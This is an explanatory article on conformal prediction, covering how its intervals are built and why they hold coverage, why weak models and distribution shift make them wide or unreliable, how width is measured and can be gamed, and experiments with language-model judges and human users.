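# Why conformal prediction intervals become too wide or lose coverage in deployment

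## What does a conformal prediction interval guarantee?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts an interval around a model's prediction and guarantees how often such intervals contain the true value, for instance 90% of the time. When the model predicts badly, the intervals have to be so wide to meet this guarantee that they rule out almost nothing. The guarantee no longer holds if the data change after calibration, and the intervals can then miss the true value far more often than the user chose to allow.

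Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Glenn Shafer and their collaborators developed conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces its earliest form to a 1998 paper by Gammerman, Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik, and lists *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, 2005) as the first book on the subject. The framework is appealing because its guarantee holds for any model, from a straight line to a neural network, and for any number of data points, with no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution.

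### Building the interval

Most users run a version called split conformal prediction, which Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002. The user picks a miscoverage level α, the share of misses they will accept, so that α = 0.1 asks for 90% intervals. The rest is short:

1. Fit a model f on one part of the labelled data.
2. Take n labelled points that played no part in the fitting. These are the calibration set. For each one compute a nonconformity score, a number saying how badly the outcome fits the model's prediction. For numerical outcomes the usual score is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|.
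3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one with rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call its value q.
4. For a new input x, return every value y whose score would be at most q. With absolute errors this is the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

Suppose a model predicts how many minutes a delivery will take, and the calibration set holds 19 past deliveries. The absolute errors, in order, are 0.3, 0.8, 1.1, 1.9, 2.4, 2.6, 3.3, 3.7, 4.2, 4.8, 5.1, 5.9, 6.4, 7.0, 7.7, 8.5, 9.6, 11.2 and 19.5 minutes. For 90% intervals the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 11.2. A delivery with a predicted time of 40 minutes therefore gets the interval from 28.8 to 51.2. The largest error doesn't affect this interval, however large it is, but a 95% interval uses rank 19, which increases the width from 22.4 minutes to 39. Above 95%, the required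 rank exceeds 19 and the interval becomes infinite.

Every delivery in this example gets an interval of the same width, whether the route is easy or hard, because the score is the absolute error. Dividing that error by σ(x), an estimate of how noisy outcomes are at input x, gives the interval f(x) ± q·σ(x), which is wider where the estimated noise is larger. The guarantee holds for either score, and for nearly any other function of x and y that the user fixes before looking at the calibration set. But Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method, because a poor score can produce very large intervals.

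### Why the coverage holds

The proof relies on ranking the errors by size. The new delivery's error will bring the total to 20. If the new delivery is the same sort of thing as the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so each rank has probability 1/20.

The interval contains the true time exactly when the new error is no larger than q, the 18th smallest of the 19 old errors. Assuming no ties, if the new error is among the 18 smallest of all 20 errors, at most 17 old errors lie below it, so it cannot exceed q. If it ranks 19th or 20th, at least 18 old errors lie below it, so it exceeds q. The interval therefore contains the true time for 18 of the 20 possible ranks, or 90%.

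For general n the same count gives a coverage of exactly k/(n + 1). Rounding up adds less than one to the rank, and so

1 − α ≤ P(the interval contains the truth) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) credits the lower bound to the 2005 book and the upper bound to a 2018 paper by Jing Lei and colleagues. The gap between the two bounds shrinks quickly as the calibration set grows. With 500 calibration points, the rank is 451 and the coverage is 451/501, or 90.02%.

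The "+ 1" in the rank accounts for the new point, and leaving it out can noticeably lower coverage in small samples. With 20 calibration errors, taking the plain 90th percentile selects the 18th smallest error and gives a coverage of 18/21, about 86%. The correct rule selects the 19th and gives about 90.5%.

This argument holds for a model of any quality, under a few conditions. For every rank to be equally likely, the new point and the calibration points must be alike, in a sense made exact below. The calibration points must also not have been used to train the model. A model usually fits its own training data more closely than new data, so errors on training points would be too small and q would be too low. Using the calibration set to choose between models can cause the same problem. Angelopoulos and colleagues include an exercise on why the guarantee fails when someone fits two models,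 keeps the one with the smaller error on the calibration set, and then builds the interval from that same set. The absence of ties matters only for the upper bound on coverage. Tied scores can push coverage above that bound but never below 1 − α, and breaking ties at random restores the bound.

Splitting the data leaves fewer points to fit the model, because some are held back for calibration. The original method, now known as full conformal prediction, avoids the split by refitting the model for every candidate outcome. Paul and Schaffer (2024), in *An Introduction to Conformal Inference for Economists*, work through an example with ten observations and no inputs, where the model is just the sample mean and the target is a one-sided 50% interval. They add a trial value to the sample, recompute the mean, and keep the trial value if its residual is among the 6 smallest of the 11. On a grid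 of whole numbers from 93 to 107, everything up to 101 passes and 102 fails, so the interval is "101 or less". This is the same ranking argument, except that the trial value is included in the fit and treated like the real data. Refitting a large model for every candidate value takes a lot of computation, so most applications use the split version.

### What exchangeability asks of the data

The formal name for "the same sort of thing" is exchangeability, which means that the calibration and test points could come in any order without changing their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent data. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, even though the first 51 determine the last. Paul and Schaffer give an example from economics, in which repeated measurements on one firm or household share a fixed component.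 The measurements are correlated, but reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution.

The guarantee may not hold for data with a meaningful order. If delivery times increase gradually through the year, a December delivery is more likely than a June one to have a large error, so the rank of its error is no longer uniform. Paul and Schaffer warn that the basic method does not apply to time series without modification.

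Exchangeability is therefore the only link between the calibration data and future data. The calibration scores measure how well the model predicts data it has not seen, and *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) describes exchangeability as what transfers that measurement to later observations. Exchangeability is an assumption about how the data arise, so improving the model does not make it true.

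### Sets of labels

Many models choose among categories, and for these, conformal prediction produces a set of labels instead of an interval. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) uses as an example an image classifier that estimates a probability for every class. The score is one minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct class, so a confident mistake scores close to 1. As before, q is the score at rank k after sorting, and the prediction set for a new image contains every label whose estimated probability is at least 1 − q.

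If there are 500 calibration images and the 451st smallest score is 0.85, the prediction set includes every label with an estimated probability of at least 0.15. A clear photograph to which the classifier assigns "fox squirrel" a probability of 0.95 gets only that label. A blurred photograph with probabilities of 0.40 for fox squirrel, 0.30 for marmot and 0.20 for grey fox gets all three. The classifier's probabilities don't have to be correct, because they are used only to rank the labels, and the calibration set determines the cutoff. The width of a prediction set is the number of labels in it.

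### An average over people and over calibration sets

The ranking argument guarantees marginal coverage, which is how often the interval contains the truth, averaged over all inputs and all calibration samples. Users often want conditional coverage, which is how often it contains the truth for a given input or group of inputs. Marginal coverage can meet its target even when coverage for some group is zero. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, group A makes up 90% of a population and group B the other 10%. The prediction sets always contain the truth for people in A and never for people in B. Marginal coverage is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%, which satisfies a 90% guarantee.

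The 90% coverage is an average over inputs, so it can be higher for some inputs and lower for others. If the noise in the data grows with x, for example, a fixed-width interval will cover too often where x is small and too rarely where x is large, while still averaging 90%. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee useful intervals with 90% coverage at every value of a continuous input, though guarantees for a few broad groups are possible.

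The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, but a team uses only one. For independent draws without ties, the long-run coverage of intervals built from a set of n points varies from set to set, following a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. With the 19 deliveries, this is Beta(18, 2). Its mean is 90%, but about 8% of such calibration sets produce intervals that cover fewer than 80% of future deliveries. Larger calibration sets reduce this variation. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest 1,000 points as a rule of thumb, and they put the typical range of coverage at that size between 88% and 92%.

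### When deployment data differ

Exchangeability can fail in several ways, and three of them have names.

- **Covariate shift:** the marginal distribution of the inputs changes while the relation of outcome to input stays the same, as when a hospital calibrates on mostly young patients and then serves older ones, with the risk at any given age unchanged.
- **Label shift:** the frequencies of the outcomes change while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same, as when flu becomes more common in winter but produces the same symptoms.
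- **Conditional shift:** the relation of outcome to input itself changes, as when a new treatment alters the prospects of patients whose records look just like last year's.

Tibshirani and colleagues describe covariate shift as a change from P(x)·P(y | x) in calibration to Q(x)·P(y | x) in testing, with P(y | x) unchanged. Here, "marginal distribution shift" means a change in the marginal distribution of the inputs, P(x). In "marginal coverage", "marginal" means averaged.

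The two-group population shows how they are connected. If group B grows from 10% to 50% of the population, coverage drops from 90% to 50%, even though nothing changes within either group and the prediction sets stay the same.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Neither bound in the coverage inequality restricts the interval's width. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a procedure that ignores the data and returns every possible value with probability 90% and the empty set otherwise, so its coverage is exactly 90%. Conformal prediction improves on this only to the extent that the score is informative. If the scores are random noise, as Angelopoulos and Bates note, the method returns a random sample of the labels, large enough to reach the target coverage. A more common case is a badly chosen regression model. *On some practical challenges of conformal prediction* (Hong and Nasreddine, 2026)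 points out that such a model will probably make large errors on the held-out data, which make the interval wide. The upper bound on coverage means the interval is no wider than it has to be to make up for the model's errors, but it doesn't limit how large those errors are.

The guarantee also does not extend to data unlike the calibration set. Suppose the delivery firm expands into a city with worse traffic. The new errors mostly rank near the top when compared with the calibration errors, so the 18-in-20 count no longer describes them, and the figure of 11.2 minutes applies only to the old city. The firm can't see this from the output, because a predicted time of 40 minutes still comes with an interval from 28.8 to 51.2 minutes, labelled 90%.

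## Why does a weak predictor give wide intervals?

The interval's half-width is a quantile of the model's errors on held-out data, so a worse model widens the interval without lowering its coverage. If the delivery firm switches to a model that doubles every error, for old and new deliveries alike, the 18th smallest calibration error rises from 11.2 to 22.4 minutes and the 90% interval becomes twice as wide. Coverage stays at 90% because doubling every error doesn't change how the errors rank.

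Lei, G'Sell and colleagues tested this on simulated data in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016; journal version 2018), the source of the upper bound on coverage. The easiest data had a linear relation and normal noise. The hardest had correlated inputs and heavy-tailed noise whose spread varied from input to input. They fitted five types of model, including random forests and the lasso (a linear regression that drops weak inputs), and built 90% split conformal intervals around each model's predictions. Coverage was almost exactly 90% for every model on every kind of data, even the hardest, where every model predicted poorly. The interval widths closely followed the models' test errors.

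### Width and R squared

A short calculation shows how much accuracy a narrow interval requires. R squared is the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains, which for this purpose means the share on new data. If the outcome has standard deviation σ, the model's errors have variance (1 − R²)σ². Suppose these errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero. Then 90% of them lie within 1.645 of their standard deviations from zero. With a large calibration set q is close to that value, and the width is twice q:

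width = 3.29 × σ × √(1 − R²)

| R squared | Width, in standard deviations of the outcome | Share of the width at R² = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.29 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2.33 | 71% |
| 0.75 | 1.64 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1.04 | 32% |
| 0.99 | 0.33 | 10% |

A model that ignores its inputs and always predicts the average has an R squared of 0, and its intervals are 3.29 standard deviations wide. A model that explains half the variance makes the intervals only 29% narrower. Halving the width requires an R squared of 0.75, and halving it again requires 0.94. If delivery times have a standard deviation of 15 minutes, a model with an R squared of 0.5 gives intervals 35 minutes wide.

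The figure 3.29 comes from the normal distribution. A model that is nearly right on 95% of inputs and very wrong on the rest can have a poor R squared and still give narrow 90% intervals, because the 90% quantile does not depend on the size of the largest errors.

### Four causes of width

An interval can be wide for four different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

Part of the error is noise that no model could predict from its inputs. For example, a delivery firm that doesn't know about an accident ahead can't predict the delay. If this noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, even a perfect model of those inputs needs 90% intervals that are 3.29 wide. Collecting more informative inputs can reduce that width.

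Noise in the outcomes sets a floor on interval width, and error that a better model would remove widens the interval further. If a model's predictions typically miss the true average outcome by δ, and the noise has standard deviation s, the total error has a standard deviation of about √(s² + δ²). The interval is therefore only 0.5% wider than the floor when δ is a tenth of s, but 41% wider when δ equals s and more than three times as wide when δ is three times s. Once δ is much larger than s, width grows almost in proportion to δ.

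A simulation by Lei and colleagues shows how large this excess can be. They generated 500 observations with 490 inputs, of which only 10 mattered, and normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary linear regression, with almost as many coefficients as observations, gave full conformal intervals with an average width of 8.05. Ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero, gave an average width of 3.35, close to the floor of 3.29. Coverage was 90.3% for both, so checking coverage alone would not reveal the difference.

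Intervals are also wider on average than necessary when easy and hard cases get the same width. Suppose errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for the easy half of inputs and 3 for the hard half. Separate 90% intervals would be 3.29 and 9.87 wide, an average of 6.58. A single width that covers 90% overall has to be 7.69, which is 17% more than that average and more than twice what the easy cases need. It is still too narrow for the hard cases, which get only 80% coverage, while the easy cases get nearly 100%.

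Finally, the calibration set may be too small. For a 90% interval, the required rank is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With eight calibration points this is 8.1, which rounds up to 9. There is no ninth error, so the interval is infinite, as it was for the 19 deliveries at levels above 95%. With 9 to 18 points, q is the largest error seen. At 18 points, this gives coverage of 18/19, or about 95%, which is more than the 90% requested. In general, the interval is finite only if n is at least 1/α − 1, or 19 points for a 95% interval and 99 points for a 99% interval.

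When the calibration set is just above the minimum size, the interval width depends heavily on chance. With nine calibration points and normal errors, the average width is 3.67 standard deviations of the error, compared with 3.29 with unlimited data. But about one calibration set in ten gives a width above 5, and about one in ten gives a width below 2.5.

Holding points back from fitting also does more harm when data is scarce. In a simulation with 100 observations and 10 inputs, Lei and colleagues obtained an average width of 3.84 from split conformal prediction and 3.53 from the full version, which doesn't split the data. Both covered about 90%. Hatstatt, Zhu and Sudret (2026) avoid splitting for this reason in *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions*. They build fast statistical stand-ins for engineering simulations, where each data point can take hours of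 computing. They use full conformal prediction and the jackknife+, a method that refits the model once for each data point, leaving that point out. The jackknife+ guarantees only 80% coverage when the user asks for 90%, though in practice it usually comes close to 90%.

### When the interval approaches the best possible one

Lei and colleagues also proved conditions under which conformal intervals become as narrow as possible. Their benchmark is a "super oracle", an imaginary forecaster who knows the true average outcome at every input and the exact distribution of the noise. Its interval is the true average plus or minus the 90% quantile of the absolute noise. If the noise is symmetric and has the same distribution at every input, this band is the shortest with 90% coverage at every input, and it has the smallest average width of any band with 90% marginal coverage.

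As the sample grows, the split conformal interval converges to this band in both position and width, under these conditions:

- The data are independent draws from one distribution.
- The noise has the same distribution at every input. It is symmetric about zero, and larger deviations are never more likely than smaller ones.
- The density of the absolute noise stays above zero near its 90% quantile, so that a small change in coverage can't require a large change in width.
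- The model is consistent, meaning that its mean squared distance from the true average outcome shrinks to zero as data accumulate.

Full conformal prediction needs one more condition, which is that changing a single outcome barely moves the fitted model.

A weak predictor fails the consistency condition. Lei and colleagues have a separate result for that case, which requires only that the model converges to some fixed function, even a wrong one, as a straight line fitted to a curved relation does. The width of the split interval then converges to twice the 90% quantile of the model's absolute errors. Someone who knew the exact distribution of those errors would use the same width, so in large samples the conformal step adds almost no width, and the excess over the super oracle comes from the model. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) similarly concludes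 that, in some settings, guaranteeing marginal coverage does not widen the intervals.

These results concern large samples. Hong and Nasreddine prove that, at a given sample size, no interval has the shortest mean length among bounded intervals with guaranteed coverage for every distribution. The condition on the noise also excludes data in which some cases are harder to predict than others. For such data, a fixed-width interval stays too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others, no matter how much data is available.

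### Label sets

Prediction sets for categories grow for the same reason. If a classifier often gives the correct label a low probability, q is high and the set includes unlikely labels.

Suppose a classifier answers questions with four options, and ranks the correct answer first 60% of the time, in its top two 80% of the time and in its top three 92% of the time. If every prediction set has the same size, each needs three options to reach 90% coverage. Varying the size lowers the average if the classifier's probabilities separate easy questions from hard ones, but accuracy still limits how small the average can get. *C-Adapter* (2024) derives a lower bound on the average set size that holds even for an ideal score. The bound rises as the correct label falls outside the classifier's top choices more often. *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets* (2023) analyzes set size using the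 distribution of the scores. Small sets require most scores to be low, which usually takes a model that generalizes well.

Better language models also reached the same coverage with smaller sets in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025). *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) compared Qwen and Jais at a 90% coverage target. Qwen's sets contained only one option for 23% of the English questions. Jais, which was less accurate, gave single-option sets for 1% of the English questions and 0.2% of the Arabic ones.

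### A worked case: language models as judges

Developers often use a language model to grade texts because human graders are slow and expensive. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts conformal intervals around these grades to show where a human's rating of the same text would probably fall.

The judge rates a text from 1 to 5. Sheng and colleagues used each conformal method to turn the judge's log-probabilities for the five possible ratings into an interval for the human rating, with a target of 90% coverage. They compared nine methods and three judges, including GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. Two of the six datasets, SummEval (1,600 items) and DialSumm (1,400 items), contained summaries. Three people had rated each summary on consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance, and the study treated the average of their ratings as the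 true rating. The other four datasets contained written reasoning rated for overall quality, with only about 200 items each. The researchers split each dataset in half at random, calibrated on one half and tested on the other, and averaged the results over 30 such splits.

On a scale from 1 to 5, an interval 4 points wide excludes nothing. With GPT-4o mini as judge, conformalized quantile regression, which starts from estimated lower and upper quantiles instead of a single prediction, gave mean widths of 1.15 to 2.87 on SummEval. On the reasoning datasets it gave 3.04 to 3.82. Other methods were narrower there, but they missed the coverage target:

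| Method (mean width / coverage) | CosmosQA | DROP | e-SNLI | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformalized quantile regression | 3.53 / 95.3% | 3.82 / 96.7% | 3.04 / 96.6% | 3.53 / 95.7% |
| LVD | 3.10 / 84.0% | 2.49 / 83.1% | 2.17 / 86.2% | 3.08 / 89.6% |
| R2CCP | 2.96 / 85.9% | 2.43 / 84.7% | 1.75 / 84.0% | 2.15 / 85.1% |
| Conditional histogram regression | 2.54 / 73.1% | 1.86 / 68.9% | 1.36 / 72.2% | 1.98 / 78.7% |

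LVD gives more weight to calibration points that resemble the new point, and the last two methods estimate a probability for each part of the scale.

The small datasets, which Sheng and colleagues suggest led to poor calibration, can't be the whole explanation. A small calibration set makes coverage vary more from split to split, but the average over 30 splits should still be close to 90% or above. Something in these methods must have departed from the ranking argument. They may have used the same points for both fitting and calibration, which split conformal prediction doesn't allow. The step that turns five log-probabilities into a predicted rating has to be fitted on data, and the paper describes only a calibration half and a test half.

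Coverage also fell short because some intervals narrowly missed a whole-number rating, for example by ending at 3.9 when the human had given a 4. Sheng and colleagues therefore moved the endpoints to the nearest available ratings. Average widths hardly changed, but LVD's coverage rose above 90% on all four reasoning datasets. Conditional histogram regression still reached only 79% to 83%. The narrowest intervals with at least 90% coverage were 3.13 points wide on CosmosQA, 2.52 on DROP, 1.71 on e-SNLI and 3.09 on GSM8K. An interval from 2 to 5 is 3 points wide and contains four ratings, so on CosmosQA and GSM8K even these intervals ruled out only about one rating in five.

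Most of this width comes from the judge's errors. GPT-4o mini's probability-weighted average ratings had a mean squared error between 1.05 and 1.70 on the reasoning datasets. For normal errors of that size, the formula gives widths of 3.4 to 4.3, not far from those of conformalized quantile regression. That method also exceeded its target coverage, so some of its width was unnecessary. The excess probably arose because whole-number ratings produce many tied scores. The formula is only a rough guide for ratings. On SummEval, R2CCP's predictions of fluency and relevance had nearly the same mean squared error, 0.44 and 0.42, but its intervals for fluency were less than half as wide as those for relevance.

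It is harder to say how much of the judge's error comes from noise in the human ratings. As a comparison for the summaries, Sheng and colleagues used one randomly chosen human rating to predict the average of all three. On SummEval this gave interval widths of 0.67 for consistency, 2.00 for coherence, 1.33 for fluency and 2.00 for relevance. R2CCP with GPT-4o mini gave 0.62, 2.65, 1.14 and 2.08 respectively, so the judge did about as well as a single person except on coherence. Disagreement between raters therefore probably accounts for much of the width on summaries. The comparison favors the human, whose own rating makes up a third of the average. The reasoning datasets have no such comparison, so the split between noise and avoidable error there is unknown.

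Changing the judge had little effect on interval width. On each reasoning dataset, the widths from conformalized quantile regression differed by at most 0.18 points across the three judges. On SummEval, the larger GPT-4o gave almost the same widths as GPT-4o mini. But these are old models, and the results don't show how wide the intervals would be with a current one.

Uneven difficulty probably doesn't cause the widest intervals, because conformalized quantile regression adjusts the width to each item. Statistical tests found strong evidence that error size varied with the judge's output on the summaries. The evidence was inconsistent on the reasoning datasets, though tests on 200 items can easily miss such a pattern.

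The number of calibration points can't directly explain the width either. Half of 200 items leaves about 100 for calibration, so the required error ranks 91st from the smallest, well short of the largest. Scarce data more likely widened the intervals before calibration, by making it difficult to learn how the judge's probabilities relate to human ratings. That leaves prediction error as the main cause on the reasoning datasets, though an unknown share of that error is due to the human raters.

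Liu (2026) tried combining the same three judges in *Robust Conformal Consensus*. Each judge gets its own interval, calibrated on 40% of the data. The method then averages the endpoints, giving more weight to judges that have tended to agree with the others. Liu recalibrates the combined interval on another 10% of the data and tests it on the remaining half.

Combining the three judges' intervals narrowed them little or not at all. With conformalized quantile regression, the combined intervals on the reasoning datasets were 3.46, 3.81, 3.00 and 3.42 points wide, within 0.03 of the average width of the judges' separate intervals. Averaging endpoints gives an interval of average width, so any narrowing had to come from the recalibration step. That step can shrink intervals that cover too much, and the separate intervals covered about 96%. It should also widen intervals that cover too little,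 and Liu proves that the final interval has at least 90% coverage. Yet with conditional histogram regression, the combined intervals covered only 74% on CosmosQA, which was also the average coverage of the three judges' separate intervals.

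## When is an interval too wide to be useful?

An interval is too wide when its user can't make a decision based on it, so the same interval can be narrow enough for one person and too wide for another. The delivery firm's 95% interval runs from 20.5 to 59.5 minutes around a predicted time of 40. A customer who will be at home for the next hour can order, because the whole interval falls within the hour. A customer who has to leave in 45 minutes can't tell whether the delivery will come in time. The 90% interval, from 28.8 to 51.2 minutes, is 43% narrower but still includes times after 45 minutes. The half-width would have to be under 5 minutes to exclude them.

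People who compare methods rarely have one particular decision in mind, so they rely on general measures of width.

### Measures of width

The most common measure of interval width is the mean over a test set. It has the units of the outcome, so a mean width of 22 minutes for predicted delivery times is hard to judge without knowing how much delivery times vary. Some weighted methods abstain by returning an infinite interval, and a single infinite interval makes the mean infinite. The median width and the share of infinite intervals are more informative in that case.

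Dividing an interval's width by the outcome's range makes it possible to compare intervals measured in different units. The language-model judge's intervals of 3.53 points on a scale from 1 to 5 take up 88% of the range. This works less well for outcomes without fixed limits, such as delivery times, because one extremely late delivery stretches the range and makes every interval look narrow. Extreme values have less effect if the width is instead compared with that of an interval someone would give without a model, such as the middle 90% of past outcomes. If delivery times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, that interval is 49 minutes wide, and the firm's 22.4-minute interval is 45% as wide.

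Coverage alone is a poor measure of quality, because the widest interval always has the highest coverage. For example, a firm that predicts that every delivery will take 0 to 24 hours will almost never be wrong.

The Winkler score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, combines width and misses in one number. For an interval from l to u and an outcome y, it is

S = (u − l) + (2/α) × d,

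where d is the distance by which y falls outside the interval, or zero if y is inside. Lower scores are better. At α = 0.1, every minute outside the interval counts as much as 20 minutes of width. If the interval is 28.8 to 51.2 and the delivery takes 45 minutes, the score is just the width, 22.4. If the delivery takes 55 minutes, it misses by 3.8 and the score is 22.4 + 20 × 3.8 = 98.4.

Averaging the score over the 19 past deliveries shows how it treats intervals of different widths:

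| Half-width (minutes) | Width | Average penalty for misses | Average Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the bare prediction) | 0 | 111.6 | 111.6 |
| 9.6 | 19.2 | 12.1 | 31.3 |
| 11.2 (the 90% interval) | 22.4 | 8.7 | 31.1 |
| 19.5 | 39.0 | 0 | 39.0 |
| 60 | 120.0 | 0 | 120.0 |

Very narrow and very wide intervals both score badly. In general, the interval with the best (lowest) expected score cuts off a share α/2 of the outcomes at each end. The score penalizes a miss more the further the outcome falls outside the interval, which may not suit the user. For the customer who leaves after 45 minutes, a delivery one minute late is as bad as one 20 minutes late.

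The user can also set the width first. A doctor may have time to consider only five diagnoses, so a set of 30 is useless whatever its coverage. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a method that takes the largest acceptable set size and returns the coverage level this size allows. In one example, a limit of five labels gave a miscoverage level of 0.07. Ordinary conformal prediction doesn't permit this, because its rank-based guarantee holds only if the user chooses the level before seeing the data. The method replaces ranks with e-values, a form of statistical evidence that remains valid when the user chooses the level afterwards.

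### How to shorten the average without better predictions

Most papers report coverage and mean width together, and treat a method as better if its intervals are shorter at the same coverage. Min, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, showed that a useless procedure can win this comparison. They call it the prejudicial trick, and it can be added to any conformal method:

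1. Pick a number p between 1 − α and 1.
2. For each new input, return a null result with probability 1 − p. For categories this is the empty set, and for numbers it is the predicted value alone, an interval of zero width.
3. Otherwise, return an ordinary conformal interval with the higher coverage level (1 − α)/p.

With α = 0.1 and p = 0.96, 4% of inputs get a null result and the rest get 93.75% intervals. Overall coverage is 0.96 × 93.75% = 90%, as requested.

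Min and colleagues illustrate the trick with two doctors. In past data, 60% of patients recovered within 4 years and 80% within 5. Alice tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Bob tells three quarters of his patients "0 to 5 years" and the remaining quarter, chosen at random, that they will recover immediately. Both doctors' intervals cover 60% of patients, but Bob's are narrower on average (3.75 years versus 4), even though a patient who asks him twice may get two different answers.

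The trick reduces the mean width only if width grows by a smaller percentage than coverage does. With normal errors, it instead raises the mean width from 3.29 standard deviations to 3.58 at p = 0.96. It would also fail for the delivery firm, where going from 90% to 95% coverage adds almost 17 minutes. It works when most errors are about the same size. If a model is always wrong by roughly 10 minutes, q has to be a little over 10 for almost any coverage level, so the extra coverage adds very little width.

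Min and colleagues created this situation deliberately by adding a constant of 5, 10 or 20 to the outcomes in ten regression datasets. The trick reduced the mean width on nine of them, by 5% at most, and coverage stayed at about 90%. The ordinary intervals were only slightly wider than twice the added constant, so nearly all of their width came from the bias. Removing the bias would have narrowed them far more than the trick did. The experiment therefore shows that the loophole exists, but not that published methods benefit much from it. Min and colleagues present it as a warning that complicated methods with random components might benefit from the same effect without their designers noticing.

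Min and colleagues propose a check called "interval stability". A tester runs the method many times on the same input and calibration set, computes the variance of the interval's width, and averages that variance over inputs. The result is zero for any deterministic method and positive for the trick. It was also positive for a method that adapts the width to each input using a noise estimate retrained on every run, although Min and colleagues don't attribute that method's shorter intervals to randomness.

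A stability of zero rules out only randomness. For example, a firm could give null results to orders whose numbers end in 00, 01, 02 or 03. If order numbers are unrelated to delivery times, coverage and mean width would be the same as with the random version, but the stability would be zero.

The Winkler score is harder to game with null intervals because it penalizes the misses they cause. Choosing at random between two intervals never gives a better expected score than always returning the interval with their averaged endpoints. At the 60% level, Bob's expected score is worse than Alice's by at least a quarter of a year, whatever the remaining recovery times are.

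### Experiments with people

These measures leave out the person who uses the output. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme users. One is an expert who recognizes the correct label whenever the set contains it, so accuracy equals coverage and set size doesn't matter. The other picks a label from the set at random, so if the set has ten labels, this user is right at most a tenth of the time. Several experiments have tested how strongly set size affects real people.

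The largest study is Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023). They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted 1,200 photographs into 16 categories using prediction sets. For each photograph, they tested every set that their classifier and calibration data could produce, to compare small and large sets on the same images. When the set contained the correct label, people were more accurate with smaller sets, unless the photographs were very easy. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) reports the same pattern from the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

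Some participants could choose only from the prediction set, while others could also pick a label outside it. The restricted group did better across the range of useful coverage levels. People were right 76.0% of the time without help, compared with 84.8% for the classifier, so choosing a label outside the set was on balance a mistake. When people are restricted to the set, they are certain to be wrong if it omits the correct label, but each additional label makes the choice harder, so the best coverage level has to balance these two problems. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez searched for it by testing different levels on people and keeping those that led to the most correct answers.

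In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered randomized trial to test whether sets of varying size help people more than sets of fixed size. Participants identified objects in briefly shown photographs, emotions in Reddit comments, or the type of a name in a sentence. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's top three labels, and 50 saw conformal sets with about the same coverage as the top three. The conformal sets averaged 1.68 labels for objects, 2.49 for emotions and 1.82 for names. On all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with the top three labels, and the differences were statistically significant. They were not consistently faster.

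In a follow-up on the emotion task, Cresswell and colleagues used a less efficient conformal procedure that raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, close to the 55.4% that people reached when shown the model's top three labels. Accuracy at any given set size was about the same under both procedures, but the less efficient one produced fewer single-label sets, on which people did best. The 2.2-point difference is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it is weak evidence by itself, though it agrees with the larger study. The model's own first choice was right 67.2% of the time on this task, so people with prediction sets did worse than the model alone, as they also did on the task with names.

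All these sets were small, but *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) tested much larger ones. In the experiment, 600 people each labeled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Participants saw no prediction, the model's top label, its top ten labels, or a conformal set with a coverage target of 95%. The model's estimated probabilities were shown with the top one and top ten labels but not with the conformal sets.

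On difficult images of the kind used for calibration, people with conformal sets were right 74.2% of the time when the sets averaged 8.0 labels, and 52.8% when they averaged 51.5. Each group had ten images, and the sets contained the correct label for nine of them. The two groups had different images, so part of the gap may come from the images themselves. When people with conformal sets answered wrongly, the correct label was in the set 60% of the time. On easy images, the sets were no better than the simpler displays and sometimes worse.

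Zhang and colleagues also distorted images with heavy blur, snow or frost, to see what happens when the inputs no longer resemble the calibration data. The results for difficult distorted images were:

| Average size of conformal set | No prediction | Top label | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30.1 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| 90.8 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

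Sets of 30 labels helped here, even though they were far larger than the sets that helped on ordinary images. One reason is that a set of 30 still rules out 970 of the 1,000 labels, which is useful to someone who has little idea what a picture shows. The sets also kept 90% coverage on these images, while the model's top ten labels included the correct one for only 60% of the first group and 20% of the second. Sets of 91 labels were no more helpful than no prediction.

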